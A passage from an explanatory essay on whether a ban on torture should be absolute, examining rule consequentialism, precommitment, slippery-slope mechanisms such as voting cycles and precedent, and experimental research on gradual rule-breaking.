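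The bottom row is the hardest case for the minister. With 100,000 lives at stake, allowing the exception does more good than harm even though about 98% of approvals are mistaken. She can reply that nuclear bombs are much rarer than ordinary ones, so a smaller share of the claims about them will be true. On these figures, the exception is still better if more than about one claim in 90,000 is genuine, and nobody knows the real share. The risk of error is therefore a much stronger reason for an absolute ban in cases involving ordinary bombs than in the philosophers' nuclear example.

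### Rule worship

The minister's position is open to the charge of rule worship. Smart thought we have no reason to do an act just because acts of that kind usually do good. He compared doing so to picking a man for the Australian team because all his brothers had been picked.

The error rates partly resolve this. An officer whose claim the reviewers have accepted may feel sure that his case is genuine, but on the original figures about 50 other officers with accepted claims are mistaken, and many of them will feel equally sure. Smart could reply that some officers have better evidence than average. If the police have found the bomb and filmed the suspect setting its timer, the chance that the emergency is real is higher than one in a thousand. The minister then has to argue that officers who think they have exceptional evidence are also wrong too often, which may or may not be true.

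Smart also described a case in which breaking a rule could not damage trust. A man on a desert island promises his dying friend to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realises a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so Smart thought he should give the money to the hospital. Smart admitted that he would probably keep the promise himself, and that other people would be right to condemn him if he broke it and they found out.

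Rawls discusses a similar promise, from a son to his dying father. If the practice of promising excused people whenever nobody else knew, a dying man could not get the assurance he wanted, since he would know about the exception too. Likewise, if police officers may torture when nobody will find out, every prisoner has reason to be afraid. This is a good argument against announcing such an exception. But a single secret breach would not make an exception public, so Smart can accept the argument and still ask why the man should not help the hospital.

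Schauer thought this gap might be unavoidable. An authority can have good reason to demand obedience in every case, while someone subject to the rule has good reason to disobey in a particular case.

Some philosophers see this as incoherent, since the minister cares about results and yet forbids an act with better results. Rule consequentialists reply that they are committed only to choosing rules by their results and judging acts by those rules, not to producing the most good on each occasion. In *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, Rajczi thinks that this reply, which comes from Hooker, defeats the most common forms of the objection. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the reply is less secure for people who start from a commitment to good consequences and adopt rules for that reason. The minister is one of them. She can justify her law by its results, but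 that argument does not show that every breach would make things worse.

### Would the best rule contain the right exceptions?

Another objection is that a rule chosen for its results would have an exception wherever breaking it did more good. "Do not steal" would list every case in which theft was beneficial, and rule consequentialism would then require the same acts as act consequentialism. Hooker answers that people could not learn such a rule, would abuse it when tempted, and would trust each other less. This answer works well against a long list of exceptions, but less well against a ban on torture with one exception for nuclear bombs, which would be easy to teach.

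Hooker allows exceptions to rules. He thinks the best code would include a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. That rule applies only when far more good is at stake than usual, so people could not invoke it for small gains. This brings his theory close to threshold deontology, and it has a similar problem with vagueness. A disaster bad enough to justify a lie may not be bad enough to justify hurting an innocent person, and Hooker concedes that the theory may need to be clearer about this.

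The minister therefore has to show that even a narrow exception would do more harm than good. She can appeal to the officials' error rates or argue that the exception won't stay narrow.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule warns that people who design strict rules tend to focus on one danger and overlook others. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, he recalls a proposal to forbid the United States to keep an army in peacetime, in case its rulers used it against the people. Alexander Hamilton answered that a country without an army would invite an invasion, which would destroy liberty just as surely. Vermeule argues that biases also exist on every side. Frightened officials may exaggerate a threat, complacent ones may ignore it, and the legislators who write a ban may be overreacting to a recent scandal. He wants legislators to weigh all the risks when they design a rule, and to accept a strict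 one only where it is better than the alternatives.

The minister can do this and still choose the ban, as long as she counts what the ban gives up. In the original example, a ban gives up 162 lives (0.9 × 180) for every 1,000 claims to avoid harm equal to 999 deaths.

### Keeping the rule while knowing why it is absolute

The ban works only if officers keep it when they are most tempted to break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a mere rule of thumb "a paper shield against temptation". Suppose an officer has learned that the law has no exceptions because officers make so many mistakes. With a suspect in front of him, he will naturally ask whether he is making a mistake now, and if he thinks he isn't, the reason he learned will no longer seem to apply.

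Bernard Williams raised a related objection to Hare. Finding torture unthinkable is a way of seeing the prisoner and what the torturer would be doing to him. Williams thought a person could not see the situation that way while also regarding his own horror as a useful means to good results. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think at the same time about tactics, victory and the general principles he learned in training. But a commander drops a principle when it stops helping him win, and the minister needs officers who won't drop the ban.

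Hare's better answer appeals to the emotional effects of upbringing. He imagines himself smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage. When the guards ask what is in it, he lies and feels guilty, although he is certain he ought to lie. He thinks he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. An engineer who departs from a rule of thumb has no such feeling, so Hare thinks it is misleading to call moral principles rules of thumb.

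People can plausibly feel the force of a rule without believing that it is absolute. But the man at the border does lie, and Hare approves. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, adds that everyday principles conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people would have to turn to critical thinking very often. An officer who has learned both to protect the public and never to torture faces such a conflict as soon as he believes there is a bomb. If he settles it by critical thinking, he is again weighing the individual case.

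People who doubt their own resolve sometimes arrange for something else to restrain them, which philosophers and economists call precommitment. The philosopher Jon Elster took his main example from Homer in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. Schelling described a clinic in Denver where cocaine addicts wrote letters confessing their addiction. A doctor might address his to his licensing board, and the clinic would mail it if a random test found cocaine. Neither Ulysses nor the doctor has to believe that giving in is absolutely wrong, because the ropes and the letter work whatever he comes to believe later.

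A government can try something similar by refusing to train anyone in torture and by giving independent prosecutors the power to charge officers who use it. Elster came to stress a limit of this comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he argued that people who write constitutions usually bind others rather than themselves. A society also has no outside agent to enforce its commitments. Ulysses's crew could hold him to his earlier decision because they couldn't hear the song, whereas judges and prosecutors may be as frightened of the bomb as the police are.

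*Optimizing Constitutionalism* gives an example from American free-speech law. Since 1969 the government has been allowed to ban speech to preserve public order only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Vermeule argues that judges relax this test when they see a grave threat. In 1979 a federal court stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, although nobody had plausibly shown that the magazine intended to cause imminent harm.

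## How one exception can lead to others

The minister's other argument for a torture ban without exceptions is that an exception would widen. A parliament that allows torture only to find nuclear bombs may intend to go no further, so she has to explain who would extend the power and why the exception would make them more likely to do so.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that other people will later make decision B, which you oppose. An old objection, sometimes attributed to the English legal historian F. W. Maitland, is that people who make slippery slope arguments would avoid a sound decision today in case they have to draw a sound distinction tomorrow. This objection assumes that the same people make both decisions, while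 Volokh's definition concerns later decisions by others. A member of parliament who votes for the nuclear exception can tell a nuclear bomb from a car bomb, but she may not be in office ten years later. She needs to ask where later ministers, judges and voters are likely to draw the line, even if she is sure that they could draw it in the right place.

Volokh's definition of a slippery slope is wide enough to include a single jump, whereas Mayo, in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, has in mind a series of intervening steps. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, complains that earlier definitions fail to separate slippery slope arguments from other arguments about bad consequences, and Volokh's seems open to the same complaint. Volokh's reason is practical and fair, since someone deciding whether to support A has the same cause for worry however B comes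 about. But under so wide a definition, it is easy to show that slippery slopes exist and much harder to show that a particular exception will start one.

### Predictions, commitments and vague boundaries

Volokh is concerned with causal slopes, which are predictions about what people will do. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, an overview in the journal Philosophy Compass, separates these from logical slopes, which concern what a person who accepts A is committed to. John Keown, for example, argues that a doctor who ends a patient's life at the patient's request must already have judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that this judgment would equally justify killing patients who cannot make a request. Similarly, if the number of lives at stake is enough to justify torturing a bomber, it also justifies torturing his small child whenever that would work better. This argument is an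 objection to the reason given for A, so someone can find it convincing while being certain that no government will ever torture the child. A supporter of A can answer it with a better reason, for instance that the bomber created the danger and the child did not.

Another version, which philosophers widely agree is invalid, relies on vague boundaries. If officers may torture someone to save 1,000 people, the argument goes, they may also do it to save 999, since one life can hardly make the difference. Repeating this step enough times would permit torture to save a single life. Similarly, a speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as a limit of 30, but it doesn't follow that driving at 90 is as safe as driving at 30.

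An argument that one exception will lead to others can be invalid and still describe what happens. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, imagine judges who place each case on a scale from 1, the clearest case for some action, to 0, the clearest case against it. The judges follow precedent by treating two cases alike if they are less than 0.1 apart. If the action is torture and they allow it in a case at 0.95, they then allow it at 0.90, and then at 0.85. After seventeen steps of 0.05 they allow it at 0.10, where the case against torture is almost as clear as it could be. They have wrongly assumed that if each case resembles its neighbour, the last must resemble the first. The order of the cases also matters. If the judges had begun by refusing torture at 0.05, the same habit could have led them to refuse it at 0.90.

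### What the first step changes

A first step can make the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a proposal to put police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and 60% want cameras with both. Within each group that wants cameras, 30% think the system costs too much. A proposal for the full system gets 42% of the vote and fails, but a proposal for plain cameras gets 56% and passes. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs little, so the objection about money disappears and 60% vote for it, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. Torture has set-up costs too. A state that means to torture a few suspects competently needs trained interrogators, somewhere for them to work and doctors willing to attend, but it can then torture one more prisoner at little extra cost.

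The first step can also remove a legal obstacle to the next. American police are not allowed to search every house in a city for guns. But if the law first makes owners register their guns, a judge may accept the register as sufficient grounds to search the homes of owners who ignore a later ban. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh grants that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

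Some voters will support a second exception once the first is made because they dislike unequal treatment. Suppose a state that funds only public schools is considering vouchers for private ones, and that changing the law takes 55% of the vote. Vouchers for all private schools would get 50% and fail. Vouchers for only secular private schools get 60% and pass. Some people who voted against these vouchers think funding only secular private schools is worse than funding all private schools or none, so a proposal to include religious schools now gets 60% as well.

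Judges may feel this pressure more than voters do, because they must give principled reasons for treating cases differently. Rizzo and Whitman quote an argument by Wibren van der Burg in which two judges reach a result neither would have chosen. Suppose the law already allows torture to find a nuclear bomb. Judge Y would extend this to a bomb in an apartment building, but not to a kidnapping. Judge X thinks the apartment bomb and the kidnapping are much alike, and would allow torture for neither. Judge Y hears the apartment case and allows torture. Judge X then hears the kidnapping case, respects that precedent, still sees no difference between the two crimes, and so allows torture.

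Limits can also give way because they are hard to administer. A court might relax a rule of criminal procedure only for especially serious crimes. Legislators will keep describing new crimes as serious, and judges hesitate to contradict them, so the exception may come to cover more and more offences. A torture law limited to "grave" emergencies would put judges in the same position. The same difficulty can instead favour liberty. The US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abandoning its rule that obscene material has no constitutional protection, partly because the test for obscenity was hard to apply.

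People also treat the law as evidence of what is right. Someone who knows nothing about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, may reasonably guess that it is dangerous because Congress banned it. People who have thought little about torture may likewise infer from a law permitting it that someone competent found it acceptable. Volokh expects this effect mainly where people have no strong feelings already, trust the legal system and find the subject complicated. Many people have strong feelings about torture, which should protect the ban to some extent, but fewer have firm views on how many hours a prisoner may be forced to stand or go without sleep.

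The Vermont Supreme Court reasoned from existing law in this way in *Baker v. State*, which held that the state had to give same-sex couples most of the benefits of marriage. The state had argued that it preferred children to have parents of both sexes. The court answered that the legislature had already let same-sex couples adopt, and cited laws against discrimination and hate crimes. Critics had once called it "arrant nonsense" to think that a hate-crime law could lead to gay marriage. Many people welcomed the result, and Volokh's mechanisms don't require B to be bad.

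Attitudes to a rule may also change as its exceptions accumulate. People still see a rule after one rare exception, but after several, some may decide that the law contains no principle at all or that exceptions are now the norm.

Other changes are too small for anyone to fight about. Volokh's example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles. These are rare, so most voters would not care, and anyone who campaigned hard against the ban would look like a fanatic. Reporters also lose interest, because the sixth step in a series is hardly news. An interrogation manual could change in this way, allowing one night without sleep, then two, and eventually a week, although a proposal to go straight to a week would have caused an outcry.

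Sometimes the first step changes who has political power. Suppose half of all voters own handguns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour one by 75% to 25%. The ban has 47.5% support and fails. The legislature then makes new buyers take an expensive safety course. Years later only 40% of voters own handguns, and although neither group has changed its views, 53% of voters now favour the ban. New government programmes also create employees who want them to grow, and professional interrogators would likewise want their programme to grow.

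Politicians often speak of momentum as well. In 1991 the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure that the National Rifle Association opposed. Charles Schumer, then a congressman, said the vote had broken the association's "stranglehold" on Congress. Legislators can only guess how much harm a lobby can do them, so they treat its latest defeat as a sign that it is weaker than they thought. They may then vote for the next restriction even if their opinion of it hasn't improved.

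These mechanisms are easier to describe than to measure. Volokh illustrates much of his argument with invented electorates and says the subject badly needs empirical research. He lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible, both to do with cost. Anyone who predicts that a torture exception will spread should likewise specify which mechanisms would spread it.

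### How the reason for an exception can outgrow it

Frederick Schauer analysed slippery slopes, chiefly as they arise in courts, in a 1985 article. Rizzo and Whitman quote his definition, which contrasts an "instant case" with a "danger case". Someone who makes the argument concedes that the instant case looks harmless and that words can distinguish it from the danger case, but predicts that permitting the first will make the second more likely. If a badly worded exception for "serious threats" already covered burglary, parliament could reword it. Schauer's kind of slope remains even when the exception is well worded, so the argument must explain why people would cross a clear line.

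According to Rizzo and Whitman, one exception can lead to others because people defend a decision by citing a rule, and defend the rule by citing the theory or purpose behind it. Suppose a professor requires a doctor's note for a make-up exam. A student who missed the exam because his great-aunt died acknowledges the rule but argues that its purpose is to excuse people with a good reason. A death in the family is a good reason, he says, so the rule should have an exception for it. If the professor agrees, the next student can make the same argument about a sick dog.

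Even a sharp line can be hard to defend against this kind of argument. Suppose courts release people only from contracts they signed under a physical threat. They would then release a man who signed because the other party threatened to pull out one of his hairs, but not a man who signed in terror because the other party threatened to describe his abusive childhood to him in detail. Both cases are easy to classify. But if the rule exists to protect people from signing out of fear, the second man has the stronger claim, and his lawyer will argue that he should be released too.

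An exception that allows torture only to stop a nuclear bomb is clearly defined, but parliament has to justify it, presumably by the number of lives at stake. A chemical attack could kill as many people, and so could a long campaign of ordinary bombings. Lawyers for an interrogation service can then quote parliament's own justification to argue for torture in those cases too.

An absolute ban is harder to attack if its justification is that nobody may treat a person in this way, whatever the benefit. The minister's ban rests instead on the risk of mistakes, so any official who feels sure of his evidence can claim to be an exception.

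Sympathy can also weaken a rule, as Rizzo and Whitman argue using David Hume's contrast between justice and benevolence. A judge who releases a poor and well-meaning man from a foolish contract has the immediate satisfaction of helping him, but everyone can then rely on contracts a little less, and the people this harms are not in the courtroom. Judges also care about their reputation for following precedent, so at first only an unusually compassionate judge will make an exception. Each exception makes the next less conspicuous, and more cautious judges begin to make them too. Eventually, most judges may think the courts have become too lenient, but each still has a reason to be lenient in the case at hand.

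This is a problem for Miller's proposal to keep torture illegal in every case, because an officer on trial for torturing a kidnapper to save a child would be a very sympathetic defendant.

### How a parliament can vote for a result that most members oppose

Voters' existing preferences can be enough to produce a slippery slope, even if nothing changes their attitudes, costs or power. Suppose a parliament is choosing between no power to torture (0), a limited power to torture in order to find nuclear bombs (A), and a broad power to torture in order to prevent any planned killing (B). Its members fall into three groups.

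| Share of members | Ranking, best first | Vote on 0 or A | Vote on A or B | Vote on B or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A, 0, B | A | A | 0 |
| 30% | B, A, 0 | A | B | B |
| 30% | 0, B, A | 0 | B | 0 |
| Result | | A wins, 70 to 30 | B wins, 60 to 40 | 0 wins, 70 to 30 |

The 30% who rank the options 0, B, A would rather have no torture at all. But if the state is going to torture people to save a city, they think it unfair to refuse to do the same for the family of a kidnapped child.

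Parliament first chooses the limited power over none by 70 to 30. Some years later a member proposes the broad power, which beats the limited one by 60 to 40, even though 70% of members would prefer no power at all to the broad one. By voting for the limited power in the first vote, the 40% who wanted only that power helped bring about the outcome they like least.

This result depends on how the opponents of all torture rank the other two options. If they ranked the three options 0, A, B, the broad power would lose 30 to 70 and the limited one would be stable. Economists would then call everyone's preferences single-peaked, meaning here that nobody likes the middle option least. Volokh thinks slippery slopes are unlikely among well-informed people with such preferences and firm opinions.

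The broad power lasts only if something blocks a return to 0. On these figures, a motion to abolish it would pass by 70 to 30, and the parliament could then repeat the same series of votes. In practice there are often obstacles. Rizzo and Whitman point out that reversing a policy can be expensive. In Volokh's camera example, the voters who objected to the price have no reason to take the cameras down once the money has been spent. On a closely divided court, one judge who dislikes the broad rule but respects precedent can be enough to keep it. A government may also refuse to schedule a vote on abolition.

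Rizzo and Whitman construct a more extreme example involving welfare and immigration. Each step wins 51% of the vote, although 98% of voters prefer the starting point to the final result.

A stricter voting rule could keep the limited power from leading to the broad one in the torture example. If every change needed two-thirds of the votes, the limited power would pass with 70% and the broad one would fail with 60%. Without such a rule, the 40% can protect themselves by voting against the limited power at the start. They then keep their second choice instead of getting their last, but the limited power loses by 30 to 70 even though 70% of members prefer it to none. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for this situation, in which people reject a policy that most of them want for fear of what may follow.

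### Whether to take the first step

Fear of B is not always a good enough reason to reject A. In a 2002 draft of his article, Volokh breaks the decision into three questions: how much you like A, how much you dislike B, and how likely A is to lead other people to B. Let *p*₁ be the chance of B if A goes ahead and *p*₀ the chance of B if it doesn't. A is worth accepting only if

benefit of A > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × cost of B

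On the earlier figures, an exception to the torture ban has a net benefit of 62 lives per 1,000 claims if officials accept only 0.5% of false claims. Suppose that routine torture would do harm equal to 5,000 deaths in the time it takes for 1,000 claims to be made. If the exception raises the chance of routine torture from 5% to 6%, the expected harm is 0.01 × 5,000, or 50 deaths, so the exception is still worth having. An increase to 7% would raise the expected harm to 100 deaths, which outweighs the benefit. The break-even point is an increase of 1.24 percentage points.

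The risk of routine torture counts against an exception only to the extent that the exception increases that risk. If officials are already 30% likely to begin torturing routinely whatever the law says, and an exception would raise this to 31%, the original 30% is not an argument against the exception.

The calculation is useful even though nobody can estimate such chances to within a percentage point, because it shows how small an increase in the chance of B is enough to decide against the first step when B is terrible. When B is only somewhat bad, the first step may be worth taking even if it is likely to lead to B. Someone might, for example, favour assisted suicide for the terminally ill and expect it to spread to people with severe but non-terminal illnesses. As Rizzo and Whitman note, she could regret that extension and still prefer it to having no assisted suicide at all.

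Volokh suggests a rule of thumb for people who cannot calculate whether a step's benefits outweigh the risk that it leads to B. In areas where they strongly fear B, they should oppose even small steps unless the benefits are large or the risk of B is clearly very low. This rule counts heavily against modest extensions of police power, but less clearly against an exception for nuclear bombs, because the exception's supporters claim an enormous benefit.

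### Objections to the argument

Many people who warn about a slope already object to its first step. *Slippery Slope Arguments* points out that the prediction is believable because the first step resembles the later one, and that this resemblance also suggests that if the later step is wrong, the first is too. An absolutist who opposes the nuclear exception because she predicts it will lead to torture for burglary should add that she would oppose it even if it stayed narrow. Otherwise, her opponents may spend years designing safeguards that could never satisfy her.

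Thomas Douglas has questioned whether B is as bad as it looks, even if A makes it likely. If people will come to accept B after living with A, perhaps they will have learned something. The abolition of slavery was a step towards the acceptance of interracial marriage. A slaveholder who warned of this would have predicted correctly but been wrong to think the outcome bad. Douglas's point is strong when people change their views through experience and reflection. It is much weaker when B happens because equipment is already in place, or because a few members rank three options in an unusual order.

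Lines also hold more often than alarmed people expect, even when they are arbitrary. The voting age in the United States does not shift gradually, although judgment does not suddenly change at eighteen, because changing the age would take a constitutional amendment. Bernard Williams distinguished reasonable stopping points from effective ones. A ban on embryo experiments after fourteen days is arbitrary, since a day makes little moral difference, but the limit is clear to everyone. The distinction between a patient who ends his own life and a doctor who ends it for him seems more reasonable, yet it may fail when a patient is too paralysed to act.

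By that standard, a threshold of 1,000 lives is a poor place to stop, because outsiders can't check an interrogation service's estimate of deaths the way they can check a birth certificate. Compliance with a total ban on torture is easier to check, even though people dispute what counts as torture.

Refusing an exception can also lead to a broader one. Suppose parliament rejects even a narrow exception and a bomb then destroys part of a city. Frightened voters may demand far more than the narrow exception would have allowed. Volokh similarly argues that blocking a modest gun control can anger the public into supporting a total ban. If refusing A makes B more likely, *p*₀ is higher than *p*₁, and the danger of B becomes a reason to accept A. The risks of accepting and refusing A will seldom be equal, so this objection does not cancel the slippery slope argument, but anyone who makes that argument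 also has to consider what refusal might lead to.

A broader complaint is that people can use the argument against anything. They could use it to oppose creating a town police force, because the town may later arm the officers, armed officers may shoot innocent people, and some countries have become police states. Volokh accepts that each of these has happened somewhere, and also that we need the police.

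In 2001 David Enoch sharpened the complaint by applying the slippery slope argument to itself. Such arguments assume that people are bad at keeping to sound distinctions. If so, he argued, people will also be bad at keeping to the distinction between good and bad slippery slope arguments. Those who start using the good ones will slide into using bad ones, and would do better to use none. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, also thinks it prudent to avoid them in moral and political debate. He grants that some are cogent, but thinks people mainly use them to defend the status quo by making others afraid of change.

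Fumagalli (2020), in *Slipping on slippery slope arguments*, replies that such calls for a general ban fail, and that each argument must be assessed individually, by examining the mechanism behind it. This view is more convincing. Enoch's objection works best against slopes on which people confuse one case with another, but in the three-way vote, every member can tell the limited power from the broad one and the slide still happens. Some experimental evidence also indicates that people can distinguish likely slopes from unlikely ones. LaFollette's worry about fear is a good reason to demand a mechanism and some evidence for it, and Fumagalli agrees that whoever makes the argument bears the burden of proof.

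Fumagalli (2025), in *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty*, goes further by defending a precautionary version of the slippery slope argument for such situations. This might help the minister, who cannot say whether an exception would raise the chance of routine torture by 1% or 20%. But supporters of the exception can also appeal to precaution, because a nuclear explosion in a city would be a catastrophe of unknown probability too. The minister therefore needs another reason to put preventing the spread of torture first. Precaution supports her better when refusing the exception would do little harm, as with torture to solve ordinary crimes.

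The objection most relevant to absolute prohibitions is that a limit can stop a slide without being absolute. Volokh argues that a constitutional right to own guns, even one that allowed some regulation, could make modest gun controls easier to pass. Voters who like registration but fear confiscation could support registration, because they would expect the courts to strike down a total ban. Similarly, if the constitution ruled out the broad power to torture, the 40% in the three-way vote could safely support the limited power. Volokh says this works only to the extent that voters trust the courts. Frightened judges may not enforce the limit.

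Rizzo and Whitman add that a rule with a safety valve, meaning a way to grant exceptions in hard cases, may last longer than one without. California treats people under eighteen as minors, but a teenager who lives apart from her parents and manages her own money can ask a court for adult status. Because the most deserving applicants can get an exception, fewer people have reason to attack the age limit itself. Such exceptions are safest when they set no precedent, as in the English courts of chancery before the seventeenth century, whose decisions applied only to the parties before them. If judges instead treat each exception as a reason for the next, the exceptions can gradually erode the rule.

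## What experiments show about rules, exceptions and trade-offs

Psychologists and economists have begun to do the empirical research on slippery slopes that Volokh thought was needed. In most of their experiments, students or paid online workers can earn small sums by breaking a rule. The participants don't pass laws or interrogate prisoners, so the results bear only indirectly on a torture ban.

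### Gradual and sudden wrongdoing

The best-known evidence that people tolerate wrongdoing when it grows slowly is *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), a paper that one of its two authors no longer trusts. Gino and Bazerman asked 76 people, mostly students, to act as a kind of auditor. Each saw photographs of a jar of pennies with an estimate of how much money it held, and earned money by signing a statement that the estimate was within 10% of the truth. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the other half, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14.

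Over the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The gradual group approved 52% of them and the other group 24%, a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Three more studies, with 74, 148 and 65 participants, gave similar results. In the last of these, participants earned money only for judging the estimates correctly, and the gradual group still approved 19% of the inflated ones, compared with 3% in the other group.

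Max Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one of the four studies, which did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about papers co-written with Francesca Gino, that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He added that Gino had helped collect the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after accusations, which she denies, that she had fabricated data in other work. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, reports that a judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in her lawsuit. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling in Harvard*, report that she has asked the judge to reconsider one of them. The four papers at the centre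 of the case appeared between 2012 and 2020, so they do not include the penny-jar studies, but the failed replication is reason enough not to rely on those studies.

The evidence about people's own cheating is somewhat better. *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh and colleagues, reports four studies, each with several rounds in which participants could cheat. According to Reeck and Ariely's *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025), the gain from cheating rose step by step for some participants and all at once for others, but was the same for everyone by the end. People cheated most in the final round if the gain had risen gradually. Just before that round, they were also readier to agree with statements that excused cheating. The effect shrank when the researchers first made people cautious by having them write about an outcome they badly wanted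 to avoid and how they would avoid it.

Reeck and Ariely also describe a 2016 brain-imaging study by Neil Garrett and colleagues. As the study went on, participants told larger lies and the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded less strongly.

In three small experiments, Reeck and Ariely tested whether occasional cheating turns into constant cheating. In the first, 36 students looked at 100 patterns of dots and judged whether each had more dots on the left or the right. They earned 5 cents for answering "right" and half a cent for answering "left", whether or not the answer was true. Reeck and Ariely counted a student as a constant cheater if he gave only the better-paid answer from some point until the end, covering at least the last tenth of the patterns on which the truth paid less. By this measure, 53% became constant cheaters, compared with 19% of the 78 students in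 the second experiment.

A tenth of the patterns is a low threshold, only about five in the first experiment. A student who cheated at random on 80% of the tempting patterns would meet it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the students who met it had, on average, given only the better-paid answer since about the 41st pattern, and few runs that long would happen by chance.

The third experiment, with 79 people, tested a remedy. Of the participants who saw a running total of their earnings, 45% became constant cheaters, compared with 10% of those who instead saw how often they had answered "left" and "right". If officials respond the same way, an interrogation service that has to keep and look at a count of its exceptions may make fewer of them.

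The second experiment also bears on precommitment. Before a final paid round, the students could switch to a scheme that paid 2.5 cents for either answer. Switching cut an honest student's pay from $3.20 to $2.50, but 56% of the students switched. They may have wanted to remove the temptation to cheat, though some may only have wanted an easier task. The constant cheaters were the least likely to switch. About 33% of them did, compared with 68% of the fairly honest students. There were only 15 constant cheaters, so their figure is rough, but it suggests that a government should restrict its officials before they get used to a power.

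Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to offer a large bribe in one step than to build up to it gradually. PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) describes their first study, in which 86 students played the heads of construction companies bidding for contracts. Some could immediately invite the official who awarded the contracts on a private holiday, which gave them an advantage in all later rounds. Others had to begin with a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of later rounds, and could then add the holiday. The full bribe cost the same either way. Students were much more likely to bribe the official in the one-step version, and three further studies, including some with real money at stake, had similar results. The participants knew the large bribe was worse, since they rated it as less moral than the small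 one.

Welsh and Köbis could both be right, because their participants faced different choices. In Welsh's study, participants could cheat in every round, and the researchers raised the reward. In Köbis's study, participants who took the gradual route had to decide to be corrupt twice, and Köbis suggests that people would rather do one big wrong than repeat a smaller one.

Köbis's result may weaken the minister's case against an exception. If frightened officials can go straight to serious abuse under a total ban, an exception may add less risk than she fears.

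Experienced professionals may behave differently from students. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose, Suh and colleagues, 2020), financial executives decided whether to misreport a company's earnings, and some first faced a decision about a minor rule. They were willing to misreport when the chief financial officer was kind to staff and relaxed about earnings, whether or not a minor violation had come first. Auditors who judged the same decisions did not react to an earlier minor violation either. They thought fraud was more likely under a harsh chief financial officer, although the executives had been willing to misreport under a pleasant one.

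Laboratory findings about cheating have a poor replication record, so these results all call for some caution. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments than after recalling ten books they had read at school, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* later published 25 direct replications with 5,786 participants. The combined difference was close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction. Reeck and Ariely report further support for the idea that gradual change encourages constant cheating, but they reanalysed published data, so their result is not an independent replication.

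### Unclear rules and bad examples

Any exception to a torture ban would probably rely on vague words such as "grave". *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) reports two studies of how people treat an unclear rule, with 3,226 American participants recruited online.

In the first study, 1,620 people each moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finish line. They started with £1 and lost 5 pence for every second they took. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green and that nobody would punish them for breaking it. The light turned green after 12 seconds, so waiting cost about 50 pence compared with going straight through. For half of the participants, the light turned yellow for the last three seconds before green, and the rule did not mention yellow. Some participants also saw what an earlier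 participant had done.

| Sequence of lights | What the earlier participant did | Share who waited for green |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green | No earlier participant shown | 58% |
| Red, green | Went through red at once | 47% |
| Red, green | Went after nine seconds, still on red | 39% |
| Red, green | Waited for green | 64% |
| Red, yellow, green | No earlier participant shown | 39% |
| Red, yellow, green | Went through red at once | 31% |

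The yellow light cut compliance by 19 percentage points, although going on yellow saved people only about 15 pence. Seeing someone break the rule cut compliance by 11 or 19 points, depending on when that person moved, while seeing someone follow it raised compliance by only six points. People who saw both the yellow light and someone going at nine seconds behaved about the same as people who had only one of these excuses. Molleman and colleagues infer that many people obey a rule until they find a convenient reason not to, and that one such reason is enough.

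These effects are modest by Cohen's *h*, the usual measure for comparing two proportions, on which 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The effect was 0.38 for the yellow light and 0.23 for the person who went through red immediately.

The second study, with 1,606 other people, helps to explain the first. Participants rated how socially appropriate each choice was, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 4 (very appropriate), and earned a bonus if their rating matched another participant's. Going after nine seconds got an average rating of 1.81 when the light was still red and 2.49 when it was yellow. Bad examples, by contrast, barely changed how much participants disapproved of breaking the rule, but made them expect about eight more people in every hundred to break it. Similarly, an officer who hears that colleagues are mistreating prisoners may still think it wrong but come to believe that everybody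 does it.

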